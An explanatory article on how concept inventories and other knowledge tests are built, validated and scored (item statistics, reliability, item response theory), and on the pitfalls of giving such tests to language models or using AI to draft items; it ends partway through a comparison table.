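# Knowledge tests for comparing language models: how they are built, validated and fairly used

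## What a knowledge test is meant to show, and what changes when a language model takes it

A knowledge test is a set of questions on one field, with a rule for scoring the answers. People use it to estimate how much a test-taker knows about that field. Teachers have long given such tests to students. Researchers and AI developers now also commonly give them to large language models, which are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, and use the scores to say which model knows more. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) cites the technical report on OpenAI's GPT-4, which has a table of the model's results on the SAT, the GRE and other exams beside human score distributions, and similar tables in the reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.

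An item is one question of a test. The Biology Concept Inventory (BCI), a test of about thirty items for students of introductory biology, contains one that asks the reader to imagine a molecule of ADP inside a bacterial cell. How would it "find" an ATP synthase, the enzyme that turns ADP into ATP, the molecule from which cells draw their energy? The item offers four answers:

- the ATP synthase would grab it;
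- its electronegativity (its pull on electrons) would draw it to the enzyme;
- the cell would pump it to the right place;
- random movement would bring it there.

The question text is the stem. The correct option, random movement, is the key, and the three wrong options are the distractors. The distractors in this item come from students. *Understanding Randomness and its Impact on Student Learning* (Garvin-Doxas and Klymkowsky, 2008) reports that many students do not believe random processes can accomplish anything, based on more than 500 written answers to open questions and 28 interviews. A concept inventory is a short multiple-choice test of central ideas whose distractors come from learners' misconceptions. Its makers also phrase the options in students' language, because expert wording would give the key away (Klymkowsky and Garvin-Doxas, 2008, *Recognizing Student Misconceptions through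 Ed's Tools and the Biology Concept Inventory*).

People do choose the distractors. Champagne Queloz, Klymkowsky and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)*, gave the test to 475 Swiss pupils aged 17 and 18, and 60% of them chose an answer in which something actively moves the ADP. Only about 49% of second-year biology undergraduates at two Swiss universities chose the correct answer.

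The construct of a test is the knowledge or ability that its makers intend it to measure. For the ADP item, it is the understanding that undirected motion alone can bring molecules together. A correct letter is only indirect evidence of that understanding. Champagne Queloz and colleagues point out that a student who finds the distractors implausible can reach the correct answer by elimination. The makers of the Force Concept Inventory, a test of Newtonian mechanics, interviewed students about their choices and often found Newtonian answers that rested on non-Newtonian reasons. Adams and Wieman (2010), in *Development and Validation of Instruments to Measure Learning of Expert-Like Thinking*, recount that the makers therefore treated any score below 80% as only an upper bound on what a student understood.

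### From a score to a claim about a field

People who read a test score usually want to know how the test-taker would do on questions that are not in the test. A score supports that inference only if the items are a fair sample of the field and a second attempt would give much the same result.

MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions for language models, is an example of how sampling can go wrong. Sühr and colleagues count 303 chemistry questions in it and 1,763 law questions. A plain average over all questions therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, and a model that is much weaker in chemistry can still score higher overall because of its law answers. The average correctly measures accuracy on MMLU but is misleading as a measure of general knowledge.

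Concept inventories cover a field unevenly by design. Adams and Wieman recommend testing a limited set of important, hard-to-learn ideas, which they argue usually serve as a proxy for a whole course. They reason that some teaching methods improve conceptual learning whatever the concept, so a class that has mastered the tested ideas has probably learned the others well too. That inference depends on how the course was taught, and a language model has taken no course. Its score on the BCI therefore supports a weaker claim about its knowledge of the rest of biology until someone checks directly whether the score predicts that knowledge.

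Testing specialists judge such claims by the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published it jointly since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. Shepard (2016), an education researcher, calls this the consensus definition after a century of disagreement, and stresses that it treats interpretation and use as a single idea.

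On this definition, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores for a stated purpose and population, not to the test itself. A low average on the BCI may be good evidence that a first-year class misunderstands random motion, but the same test may be poor evidence for deciding which applicant should enter medical school. Ranking test-takers is a new use for most concept inventories. Adams and Wieman say that such tests are meant to give feedback on teaching, so the group's results matter more than the order of individuals. A researcher who uses an inventory to rank two language models changes both the purpose and the population, and needs separate evidence to support each change.

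Population matters because the evidence behind a test came from particular people. Adams and Wieman insist that test makers interview students who represent the full range of people who will take the test. Sühr and colleagues use the example of the SAT, which nobody would give to young children because it was designed for older adolescents.

An interpretation of a test score can fail because the test captures too little of its construct, as when a biology test has nothing on evolution. It can also fail because something outside the construct affects the score, as when second-language readers lose marks on a biology test because its English is too difficult.

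*Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) describes reliability as the consistency of scores across occasions of testing, editions of the test, and raters who score the answers. If a pupil gets 18 items right on Monday and 9 on Thursday, having learned and forgotten nothing in between, neither score is much use. But consistency does not make an interpretation correct. A mistake in the answer key affects the scores in the same way every time, so repeated testing will give consistent but wrong results.

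Reliability is hard to measure directly in people, because a pupil who takes the same test repeatedly remembers the items. Testers instead compare the answers of many people, or their results on parts or parallel forms of a test, and estimate a typical error from the whole group.

### How a model takes a test

A student reads the paper and marks a letter, but to test a model, the tester has to settle several matters that do not come up in an exam hall. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, for example, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave 54 concept inventories, mostly in physics, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in up to 35 languages.

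The prompt is everything the tester sends to the model: instructions, stem, options, and any required reply format. Kortemeyer and colleagues sent each item as a screenshot, so that the model received what a student would see on paper. They instructed the model, always in English, to copy out the item, write its reasoning step by step, and then give the letter of its answer, all in a fixed, machine-readable format.

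The model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the more likely tokens are favored, with lower temperatures favoring them more. If the model gives the letter A a probability of 60% and the letter B 40% at a temperature of 1, the figures become about 69% and 31% at 0.5, and about 55% and 45% at 2. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated replies are nearly identical.

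Because of sampling, a model can answer the same item with different letters, so testers submit each item more than once. A run is one independent submission of an item, with no memory of earlier ones. Kortemeyer and colleagues made three runs per item, which gave them 14,022 answers to 4,674 items. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, with five runs per item at each model's default temperature. Those questionnaires cover attitudes, but the same procedure can be used for knowledge tests. They also presented the items one at a time, to keep earlier items from influencing later answers.

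Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and a reasoning setting controls how much. Because each new token depends on the text before it, a model may choose a different letter on a multiple-choice question than it would have if it had answered immediately. GPT-4o had no such setting, but instructing it to write out its reasoning steps had some of the same effect.

The interface is how the tester reaches the model. Through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, the tester controls the prompt and often the temperature. A consumer chat application may add instructions from the company, notes from earlier conversations, or a web search that could find the test itself. Kortemeyer and colleagues used a Microsoft service under a university contract that barred the company from training on their submissions, because an inventory loses its value once its items leak.

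They also recorded that they had used the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A fixed, dated version like this is called a snapshot. A product name is less precise, because the company can change the underlying model without changing the name.

The last step is answer extraction, which turns the model's written output into a scored answer. Jung and colleagues used a pattern-matching rule to find the number of the chosen option. Even with the fixed format, Kortemeyer and colleagues had to handle some exceptions. In 0.4% of responses, the model gave the Roman numeral of a picture instead of the letter of the option, and the researchers converted it by hand. Another 0.6% contained no valid answer, and they scored those as wrong.

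GPT-4o answered 81% of text-only items correctly and 49% of the items that required it to interpret an image. Even when the procedure is careful, whether the lower figure should count toward the score depends on the construct the test is meant to measure. If knowing physics includes reading graphs and diagrams, it should count. If the construct is only knowledge of physics, the screenshots also tested a second ability, and a comparison between two models could depend on which of them reads images better.

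### Where a model differs from a student

In test theory, a person's "true score" is the average they would reach over endless repetitions of a test, and testers have to estimate how far the score from a single sitting is from it. With a language model, testers can repeat the test and average the scores. Sühr and colleagues see another advantage in being able to reorder or reword the options and observe the effect on the same model, whereas a student taking the second version would already have seen the first.

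Repeating a test does not widen the sample of items, however. Kortemeyer and colleagues looked at items that GPT-4o got wrong in all three runs. The three wrong answers matched 53% of the time, compared with about 6% if the model had picked at random among four distractors. Much of a model's error thus comes from a fixed way of responding to a given item, so a hundred runs of one inventory will give a very precise score on that inventory but add little information about the model's knowledge of the rest of the field.

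A model's training data may also have included the test items or their answers. This is called contamination, and it resembles a student having seen the exam in advance, except that the tester usually cannot find out by asking. OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4o's training data, so Kortemeyer and colleagues could not rule contamination out. They thought it plausible for a famous test such as the Force Concept Inventory and less likely for obscure ones, and they noted that researchers usually publish answer keys separately from the items, which makes it harder for a model to connect the two. This argument is reasonable, but it does not verify that the items were absent from the training data. The BCI, including the ADP item, has been free to read online for years.

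Separate test-takers are also in short supply. The 475 Swiss pupils were all different people, but Sühr and colleagues report that many of the roughly 4,500 entries on a public leaderboard for open models were adaptations of a very small number of pre-trained models, which had already been through the long first stage of training on general text. The entries were therefore not 4,500 independent test-takers. New models also arrive so fast that a sample may be out of date before anyone has finished calibrating a test on it.

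Some researchers treat a language model as one individual, while others treat its varying answers as a population, or create a population by prompting it to play many different people. Jung and colleagues treated a model as an individual, so they left out two standard checks on human tests, Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely the answers to a test's items are related) and factor analysis (a search for the few traits behind many answers). Both need a proper sample of test-takers, and nobody yet knows how to draw one from language models.

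### Three views of what to do

Kortemeyer and colleagues reuse tests that others have validated on students, because student scores give physics education researchers a more meaningful reference point than benchmarks made for AI engineers do. They add that a model with the same average score as a typical student may have quite different strengths and difficulties.

Sühr and colleagues argue that a test calibrated on people does not keep its meaning when a model takes it. They want new tests, with constructs defined for AI and evidence gathered on AI. Jung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because the models' questionnaire scores did not match their behavior in realistic tasks.

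Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that choosing a lettered option does not fully test knowledge, and that multiple-choice datasets suffer from leaked questions and shortcuts to the correct answer. They prefer formats in which the model constructs and explains its answer, but they would repair multiple choice with methods from educational testing rather than abandon it.

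## Building a test from what experts and learners think

Concept inventories like those Kortemeyer and colleagues gave to GPT-4o come from a tradition of studying how people think about a subject before writing questions on it. Adams and Wieman wrote down the full method because, as far as they knew, nobody else had. Among 16 inventories in physics, chemistry, geoscience and biology, they found only two whose makers had interviewed students both while writing the items and while checking them. *The Genetics Concept Assessment* reports that the makers of two earlier genetics tests had neither interviewed students nor consulted several teachers.

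The method has six steps:

1. Find out which ideas experts consider important.
2. Interview and observe learners to see where their thinking departs from the experts'.
3. Put open-ended questions to whole classes.
4. Turn the answers into multiple-choice items.
5. Interview experts and learners again, this time about the finished items.
6. Give the test to several classes and analyze the results.

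Test makers often have to repeat steps, because an interview or a trial exposes a faulty item and the rewritten one needs checking too. Adams and Wieman estimate that the whole process takes a good researcher with a doctorate very roughly half a year of work, spread over one to two years because students are available only at certain points in the academic year. The US National Research Council had called the need for a team of scientists, educators, task designers and testing specialists the most serious barrier to new tests. Adams and Wieman reply that one postdoctoral researcher who knows the field and has a few months' experience of education research can develop a test.

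*A Diagnostic Assessment for Introductory Molecular and Cell Biology* (Shi, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes a 24-item test built in nearly the same steps at the University of Colorado. One of its items will serve as an example throughout. It is about hexokinase, an enzyme that both humans and bacteria make. A strain of bacteria has lost its hexokinase gene and the gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA that starts the reading of a gene. A researcher gives the bacteria the human gene with a bacterial promoter in front of it. Students choose whether the bacteria will now make the bacterial enzyme, the human enzyme, a hybrid of the two, or both forms. The correct answer is the human enzyme, because the promoter does not become part of the protein.

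### Experts choose the topics

Test makers begin with the ideas that teachers want students to grasp. Adams and Wieman recommend interviewing experienced teachers or, better still, listening to a group of them complain about what their students fail to learn, because a shared complaint points to an idea that is important and hard for students. Six to ten interviews are usually enough, because an inventory is useful only if nearly all experts share the ideas in it, so an idea that only some of them mention does not belong there.

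Test makers differ on who counts as an expert. Adams and Wieman leave out graduate students in physics because they have seen people's thinking on many fundamental topics change a good deal between graduate school and a faculty post. *An adapted process to develop customized assessments* describes biology tests whose expert reviewers included graduate students and postdocs, as long as they were proficient in the topic.

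Shi and colleagues started with 15 learning goals and 43 questions, and after debate among the teachers they kept nine goals and 24 questions. The hexokinase item belongs to the goal of describing how a gene's information directs the making of a specific protein. Among the goals they dropped was distinguishing the roles of ordinary body cells and the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, which the teachers thought fitted better in a genetics course. The final list therefore depends on how courses are divided as well as on the field itself, and two language models that differ widely in what they know about the germ line could get the same score.

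### Learners supply the wrong answers

The test makers next need to know how learners think about the chosen topics. Teachers and published research on misconceptions can supply some of this, but Adams and Wieman insist on asking students directly, because an expert would never guess some of what students believe. When they asked about electric and magnetic fields, first-year science majors described an invisible force, while many students from other subjects pictured something like a farm field or a field of grass. Many future elementary school teachers in one course believed that the continents float on the oceans. Adams and Wieman therefore recruit volunteers from across the intended population and beyond it, since differences in thinking show up most clearly at the extremes.

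The interviewer gives the student a problem and asks them to think aloud while solving it. At this early stage the interviewer may also ask why the student chose an approach or what a term means to them, because the aim is to discover ideas. A dozen or so interviews usually reveal the common patterns. If none has emerged after 20, Adams and Wieman conclude that students' thinking is too diverse to measure and drop the topic.

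Interviews reach few people, so the makers then ask an entire class open-ended questions, in the students' own wording where possible. One example is "Describe what an electric field is and how you picture it". The written answers show how common each idea is and are the best source of options for the multiple-choice version. Adams and Wieman give priority to ideas that would surprise the teacher. At Colorado, the score on a physical chemistry question about gas laws rose by only 5% over one semester. After the teacher wrote a series of in-class questions on the topic, the gain in the following semester was 44%.

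Shi and colleagues interviewed six students using open-ended questions, then ran a multiple-choice pilot with 376 students. They did not first give a whole class the questions in writing without answer options, such as asking what the bacteria in the hexokinase item would produce. The pilot could measure how often students picked each listed idea, but it could not reveal ideas that the six students had not mentioned. The interviews did show the main misconception clearly. In nearly half of the answers to the hexokinase question, students assumed that the cell translates the promoter into protein along with the gene, which would give a hybrid enzyme.

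### Writing the options

An item usually has three to five distractors. Adams and Wieman take both the distractors and the correct answer from students' own answers, because students are most likely to understand that language as the test makers intend. If students' answers yield no suitable distractors, the question probably does not work as multiple choice. *Introduction to concept inventories for medical physics education* adds that some students are good at recognizing a correct answer they could not explain, and that plausible distractors based on students' misconceptions reduce this advantage.

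Every option should attract at least some students. A class can then score lower than it would by guessing, which bothers some teachers, but Adams and Wieman regard this as a sign that the test is working. This happened on another item from Shi and colleagues, about the DNA in a chromosome that a cell has copied before dividing. Even after the course, only 13% of students answered correctly, and 70% of the others chose the same distractor, in which a single chromosome contains DNA from both parents.

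Adams and Wieman also give rules for wording, which aim to keep students from finding the key, or ruling out a distractor, by test-taking tricks:

- Avoid absolute words such as "never" and "always", because students tend to reject options that contain them.
- Keep the options similar in length and grammatical form, because students look for the odd one out.
- Make every option sound equally scientific, because students skip those that do not.
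- Never combine two claims in one option, as in "A is true because of B". Such options take longer to read, and a student who believes A but not B has no good way to answer.

The hexokinase item mostly follows these rules. Each option names one outcome, and the hybrid option came from the interviews. But that option is also the longest of the four, so a few students may have picked it for its length.

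Some test makers ask students to explain their choice as well as make it. Adams and Wieman leave out such two-part questions because they want a short test, typically 20 to 30 items, that any teacher can score quickly. In *Development and Validation of Pharmacology Concept Inventory for Concept-Based Learning*, each item has an extra "unsure" option to discourage guessing, and students are then asked to explain their choice. The explanations reveal more about each student but take longer to score because someone has to read them all.

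### Checking that right answers have right reasons

The finished items go back to both experts and learners. Experts must agree that the key is correct, that every distractor is wrong, and that the item tests something they expect their students to learn. Adams and Wieman interview six to ten experts about the items and have several times as many take the test. Shi and colleagues sent a pilot version to ten biology teachers at other institutions and the final version to 15 more. More than 80% of those 15 agreed that the items were accurate, and the 25 teachers averaged 95% on the test. Students averaged 42% to 44% before their course.

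One reviewer found an ambiguity in an item about phospholipids, the molecules that make up cell membranes. Students had to choose the structure that these molecules form in water, but the answer depends on whether they are spread on the surface or injected below it. Students also had trouble with the item because its distractors used words like "hydrophobic", which a person can memorize without understanding. The makers replaced the wording with four diagrams and specified that the molecules are dispersed vigorously in water.

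In Adams and Wieman's experience, expert approval is not enough. They describe an item from the Genetics Concept Assessment that every expert found clear, but that had to be reworded because interviewed students could answer it correctly without any reasoning about genetics. Adams and Wieman therefore call for 20 to 40 student interviews on the finished items, to confirm that students read each item as intended, choose the correct answer for the right reasons, and choose each distractor because of the misconception behind it. Items often need two or three rounds of rewriting to meet these criteria.

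These interviews follow stricter rules than the exploratory ones. The student takes the test as if in class and thinks aloud, and during the test the interviewer may only remind them to keep talking. Psychologists have found that people usually perform better when they must explain their thinking. Asking for explanations would also hide habits such as picking the first attractive option without reading the rest. The interviewer may ask about particular items only after the student has finished the whole test, and Adams and Wieman treat those later explanations with caution.

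Shi and colleagues found six items that some students had answered correctly for wrong or incomplete reasons. They reworded these items and interviewed more students, reaching an average of 25 interviews per item. In the final version, an average of 90% of the interviewed students who chose the correct answer gave correct reasoning. But the interviewers asked for these reasons only after the students had finished answering, and also had them explain why the other options were wrong. By Adams and Wieman's standard, the 90% may therefore be somewhat too high.

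Finally, 1,337 students took the test before and after their courses, but Shi and colleagues calculated item statistics only from the 671 who took it in class. Of those who got the hexokinase item wrong, 42% chose the hybrid enzyme before the course and 53% afterward. The misconception from the interviews was therefore also common among students who had not been interviewed, and it persisted after the course.

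The interviews on the hexokinase item involved only students at one university, so they give no information about why a language model chooses the human enzyme.

### The Force Concept Inventory

The best-known inventory predates this method and did not follow all of it. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, built their test on an earlier one, the Mechanics Diagnostic Test. They divided the concept of force into six parts and listed 28 misconceptions under matching headings, with the answer options that signal each one. The misconceptions include the beliefs that heavier objects fall faster and that the heavier of two colliding objects exerts the greater force. The distractors came from extensive student interviews, many of them for the earlier test. But they judged the new test largely by their confidence in the earlier one, and interviewed students about the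 new items only as a precaution.

Swackhamer interviewed 20 students from Wells's classes and found that some chose correct answers for non-Newtonian reasons, as Adams and Wieman recount. Students who understood the relevant concept rarely chose a wrong option. A wrong answer on this test is therefore better evidence that a student lacks the concept than a right answer is that the student has it. For example, one item was meant to test whether students could add two forces acting on the same object, but its makers later realized that a student could choose the correct answer by believing that the stronger force wins.

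Hestenes also interviewed 16 first-year graduate students in physics, and only two showed a perfect understanding of the concepts in the test. Ten had moderate to severe trouble with the English text, mostly because they overlooked small words such as prepositions. The makers discarded two items because students usually misread them. The interviews also led the makers to accept a second option as correct on one item. The most complete answer includes the upward push of air on an object, but very few students at any level knew about this effect.

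Three years later Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, defended the test against critics. They conceded that even a random choice among five options gives a false positive, a correct answer without understanding, 20% of the time. To reduce the problem, they had covered each part of the force concept with several items in different contexts and used distractors that look reasonable to students. They judged that people who think in Newtonian terms miss fewer than 10% of the items. They based this estimate on their reading of interviews and thought it would be "overkill" to support it with the scores of physics professors. Shi and colleagues collected such scores for their test, so their claim about experts is better supported.

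### Why an altered test is a new test

Hestenes and Halloun advise teachers to give the whole inventory rather than a selection of items. The total score is the most reliable measure because a student with fragmented ideas can get individual items right but will not answer consistently across all of them. Giving the whole inventory also lets teachers compare their results with the many results from other courses.

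Adams and Wieman say that adding, removing or rewording a test's items makes the results no longer comparable with the published ones, because the makers collected their evidence on the test in its original form. Shi and colleagues say the same about their 24 items and ask anyone who uses only some of them to validate the new version.

Testing conditions matter too. In the trial by Shi and colleagues, 671 students took the second test in class as part of a graded exam and averaged 70.5%. Another 666, at a different university, took it online for participation credit and averaged 57.8%, although they had started slightly higher. The test's makers attribute the gap mainly to effort and time spent, and advise against comparing groups tested under different conditions.

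A tester who drops the items with diagrams because one model cannot read images has made a new test, and the published student averages do not apply to it. The tester can still compare two models on the shortened version, but no longer has the makers' evidence of what a score means.

### Items drafted by AI

Each test takes half a year of work, so several groups have tried having language models write the items. Küchemann, Rau and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT's quality*, tested how well ChatGPT 3.5, now several generations old, could write items without human editing. They had it write 100 five-option items, 20 on each of five topics from the Force Concept Inventory, and rejected 70. Some of the rejected items had no correct option or more than one, and others gave the answer away. One of these describes a car driving on a straight road at constant speed and asks about its motion, and its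 correct option repeats the description. Two experts rated the remaining 30 on 15 criteria, and the researchers kept the best three on each topic.

Students then took these 15 items mixed with the 30 items of the Force Concept Inventory. The researchers excluded incomplete tests, people who failed control questions such as what color the sky is, and people who answered too fast, which left 173 students. The ChatGPT items were easier, with a median of 69% correct answers against 57% for the inventory. They also had lower discrimination, meaning they separated strong test-takers from weak ones less well. Measured as the share of correct answers in the top quarter of students minus the share in the bottom quarter, median discrimination was 0.45 for the ChatGPT items and 0.62 for the inventory.

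Küchemann and colleagues suspect that the distractors were weaker because they did not come from students' misconceptions. That fits the reasoning behind the six steps, but the trial did not isolate the cause, for instance by testing the same stems with new distractors. The 15 items were also the best of 100, so the result is a best case for that model working alone.

In practice, educators usually edit what a model drafts. Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in Singapore in *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*. For each of 30 topics, clinician-educators wrote one item and ChatGPT-5.1 drafted another, using the same sample question and writing guidance. The study team reviewed and edited each AI draft. Then 73 doctors preparing for a national exam answered all 60 items without knowing which ones AI had drafted.

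The doctors averaged 19.1 out of 30 on the AI-assisted items and 21.1 on the educators' items, so the AI-assisted items were not too easy. But they discriminated less well between stronger and weaker doctors. The average correlation between a correct answer on an item and the rest of the score was 0.09 for the AI-assisted items and 0.18 for the educators' items. On six of the AI-assisted items and three of the educators' items, stronger doctors did worse than weaker ones. Cronbach's alpha was 0.38 for the AI-assisted set and 0.60 for the educators' set. The researchers projected that a test would need 116 items like the AI-assisted ones, or 48 like the educators', to reach an alpha of 0.70.

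The distractors again looked like the weak point. In 17 of the AI-assisted items and 13 of the educators' items, at least three of the four distractors each attracted fewer than 5% of the doctors. But that difference could easily be chance, and the difference in discrimination (P = .04) did not meet the threshold of .025 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple comparisons. Even among the educators' 30 items, only four reached the usual mark for good discrimination. The educators had worked from a topic plan and writing guidance, without the interviews that Adams and Wieman call for, so the trial does not show how either AI drafting or ordinary expert item writing compares with the full method.

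A German trial had a different result. Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave 145 medical students 20 neurophysiology items written by GPT-4o and 20 written by a faculty member. An expert had checked the AI items for accuracy and found nothing to change. Discrimination, again measured as correlation with the rest of the score, was practically the same, at 0.29 for the AI items and 0.30 for the faculty member's. But students answered 77% of the AI items correctly and only 48% of the faculty member's. The two 2026 trials do not settle whether AI-drafted items discriminate less well, but they suggest that difficulty is hard to predict and depends on the prompt, the subject and the editing.

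Test-takers' opinions are a poor substitute for such trials. In Singapore, the doctors rated both kinds of item equally clear and relevant. In Bonn, the researchers put false labels on half of the items, and students rated the wording lower when the label named ChatGPT, regardless of who wrote the item.

Language models have not been a reliable substitute for a trial either. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the difficulty of items from a large reading and writing test. All of them did poorly at identifying the hard items, and GPT 5.4, the most advanced, tended to underestimate difficulty. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the answers of 18 models with those of human test-takers in three school subjects and found none reliable enough to replace people in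 a trial of draft items.

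## Checking the test on people: item statistics, reliability and item response theory

The last of Adams and Wieman's six steps is to give the finished test to several classes and analyze the answers. The answers form a table with a row for each student and a column for each item, where 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one. Test makers can use this table to work out how well each item works and how much to trust the total score. Most of the calculations come from classical test theory, which treats a student's total as a true score plus random error.

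Careless answers distort all of these figures, so test makers try to remove them first. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (Meyer, Griston and colleagues, 2026) validated a 20-item test on the basics of quantum computing with 777 students from 55 courses. Credit for taking part tempts some students to click through such a test without reading it. Meyer and colleagues therefore treated any answer that took less than five seconds as a guess, and excluded students who guessed on more than a fifth of the items. This removed 6.5% of the responses that were complete enough to use.

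### Difficulty and discrimination

The difficulty index of an item, usually written p, is the fraction of students who answer it correctly. An item that nearly everyone gets right, or nearly everyone gets wrong, gives little information about how students differ, so test makers prefer values nearer the middle. *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026) recommends 0.3 to 0.9, while *Assessing Student Ability to Select an Algorithmic Paradigm* (2026) gives 0.2 to 0.8 as ideal. Meyer and colleagues accepted items down to 0.2 because many of theirs were hard to guess correctly.

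The index depends on the group tested as well as the item. An item with an index of 0.60 in a first-year class might reach 0.95 among graduate students.

The simplest measure of discrimination compares strong and weak students directly:

D = (share correct in the top group) − (share correct in the bottom group)

Suppose 100 students take a test. The tester ranks them by total score and compares the top 27 with the bottom 27. If 25 of the top group and 9 of the bottom group answer an item correctly, the shares are 0.93 and 0.33, and D, the difference before rounding, is 0.59. A value near zero means weak students do about as well on the item as strong ones. A negative value means they do better, which can happen when the answer key is wrong or when strong students notice a second meaning in the stem.

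Test makers have not agreed on a size for the two groups. Adams and Wieman have seen each group contain from 27% to 50% of the class, and say the choice matters little when there are many students. Malone, Callens and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the AI readiness gap*, used 27% for a 22-item test of AI knowledge that 528 people working in radiation oncology completed. D ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 and averaged 0.63, so every item passed the conventional minimum of 0.30.

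D ignores the students in the middle, 46 of the 100 in the example. The item-rest correlation uses everyone. For each student the tester adds up the score on all the other items, called the rest score, and then correlates it with the 1 or 0 on the item in question:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average rest score of the students who got the item right, M₀ is the average for those who got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of all the rest scores, which measures their spread. If 60% of students get the item right, and the averages are 14 and 11 with a standard deviation of 4, then r is (14 − 11)/4 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.37. The usual minimum is 0.2, but *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* prefers 0.3.

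Some testers correlate each item with a total score that includes the item itself, which makes items in a short test look better than they are. In a test of 20 equally difficult, uncorrelated items, each item would still correlate at about 0.22 with the total because it is part of that total, so a useless item would pass the 0.2 minimum. Meyer and colleagues left each item out of the total it was correlated with and found values from 0.26 to 0.51.

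A low correlation shows that an item has a problem, but not what causes it. Adams and Wieman suggest plotting the share of students who choose each option against their total score. If the best students tend to choose one distractor, the test makers know which wording to discuss in the next interview. *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* uses such curves to find faults in successive versions of an item.

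### Reliability

Testers can seldom give people the same test twice, so the most common estimate of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, needs only one sitting:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items, and a variance is the square of a standard deviation. If scores on the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. If students who do well on one item tend to do well on the others, the same students collect most of the right answers, so the totals spread further apart and alpha rises toward 1. For a 25-item test with item variances that add up to 5 and totals that have a variance of 25, alpha is 25/24 × (1 − 5/25), or 0.83.

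An item scored 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of people who answer it correctly. For a test made up of such items, testers call Cronbach's alpha KR-20, after Kuder and Richardson.

Alpha is easier to interpret when converted to a margin of error, the standard error of measurement. This is the standard deviation of the totals multiplied by √(1 − α), which in the example is 5 × √0.167, or about 2. A student's score therefore typically differs from their true score by about two items. Lee Cronbach, who gave alpha its name, came to prefer this margin to reliability coefficients, which he called "a crude device" (quoted in Adams and Wieman).

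One reason for his preference is that alpha depends on how much the group's scores vary. If a more uniform class took the same 25 items, with the same two-item margin of error but a standard deviation of 3 instead of 5, alpha would fall from 0.83 to 0.54. The alpha of 0.90 that Malone and colleagues report may therefore be partly due to the variety of their test-takers, who ranged from medical physicists, with a median score of 73%, to radiation therapists, with a median of 41%.

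Alpha also assumes that every item is equally strongly related to the construct, which is rarely true. McDonald's omega, a newer coefficient, drops this assumption. In the quantum computing test, both coefficients were 0.83.

The test-retest correlation measures consistency over time. It is an ordinary correlation between two sets of results, x and y:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

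The bars mark averages and Σ means "add up over all pairs". To avoid students remembering the test, Adams and Wieman give it to the same large course at the start of two successive years. They reason that the new class will be very similar to the old one. Because the students differ, it is natural to pair each item's difficulty index in one year with its index in the next. If four items have difficulty indexes of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 in one year and 0.25, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.75 in the next, r is 0.98. Adams and Wieman consistently get more than 0.90 for their own tests.

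A high correlation of this kind is good evidence that a class average is stable, but weak evidence about individual students. It would be high even if half the students in each class were guessing, as long as the easy items stayed easy and the hard ones hard.

Ferguson's delta measures how widely the total scores spread over the possible range:

δ = (k + 1) / k × (1 − sum of the squared shares)

Each share is the fraction of students with a particular total. On a four-item test the possible totals are 0 to 4. If the shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, their squares add up to 0.26 and delta is 5/4 × 0.74, or 0.93. Delta would be 1 if every total were equally common and 0 if all students had the same total. Testers usually want a delta above 0.90.

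### Item response theory

In classical test theory, an item's difficulty depends on who takes the test, and a student's score depends on which items are in it. Item response theory gives each student an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, on the same scale. Unlike the difficulty index, b is higher for harder items. Software then finds the values of θ and b that best fit all the students' answers.

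The simplest version is the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A student whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the ability is 1 and the difficulty 0, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. Both are measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds, so a student one logit above an item's difficulty has odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 right answers for each wrong one.

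The two-parameter model adds a discrimination value, a, for each item, so that the chance of success can rise steeply for some items and gently for others:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The three-parameter model also adds a floor, c, the chance that a student with no knowledge at all picks the key:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The table compares the models for an item of difficulty 0, with a set to 2 and c to 0.2. Its last column applies a common rule of collecting at least ten students' answers for every value the software must estimate. *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* (2019) followed this rule.

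| Model | Chance of success at ability 1 | Chance of success at ability −2 | Values to estimate for 30 items | Students needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 73% | 12% | 30 | 300 |
| Two-parameter | 88% | 2% | 60 | 600 |
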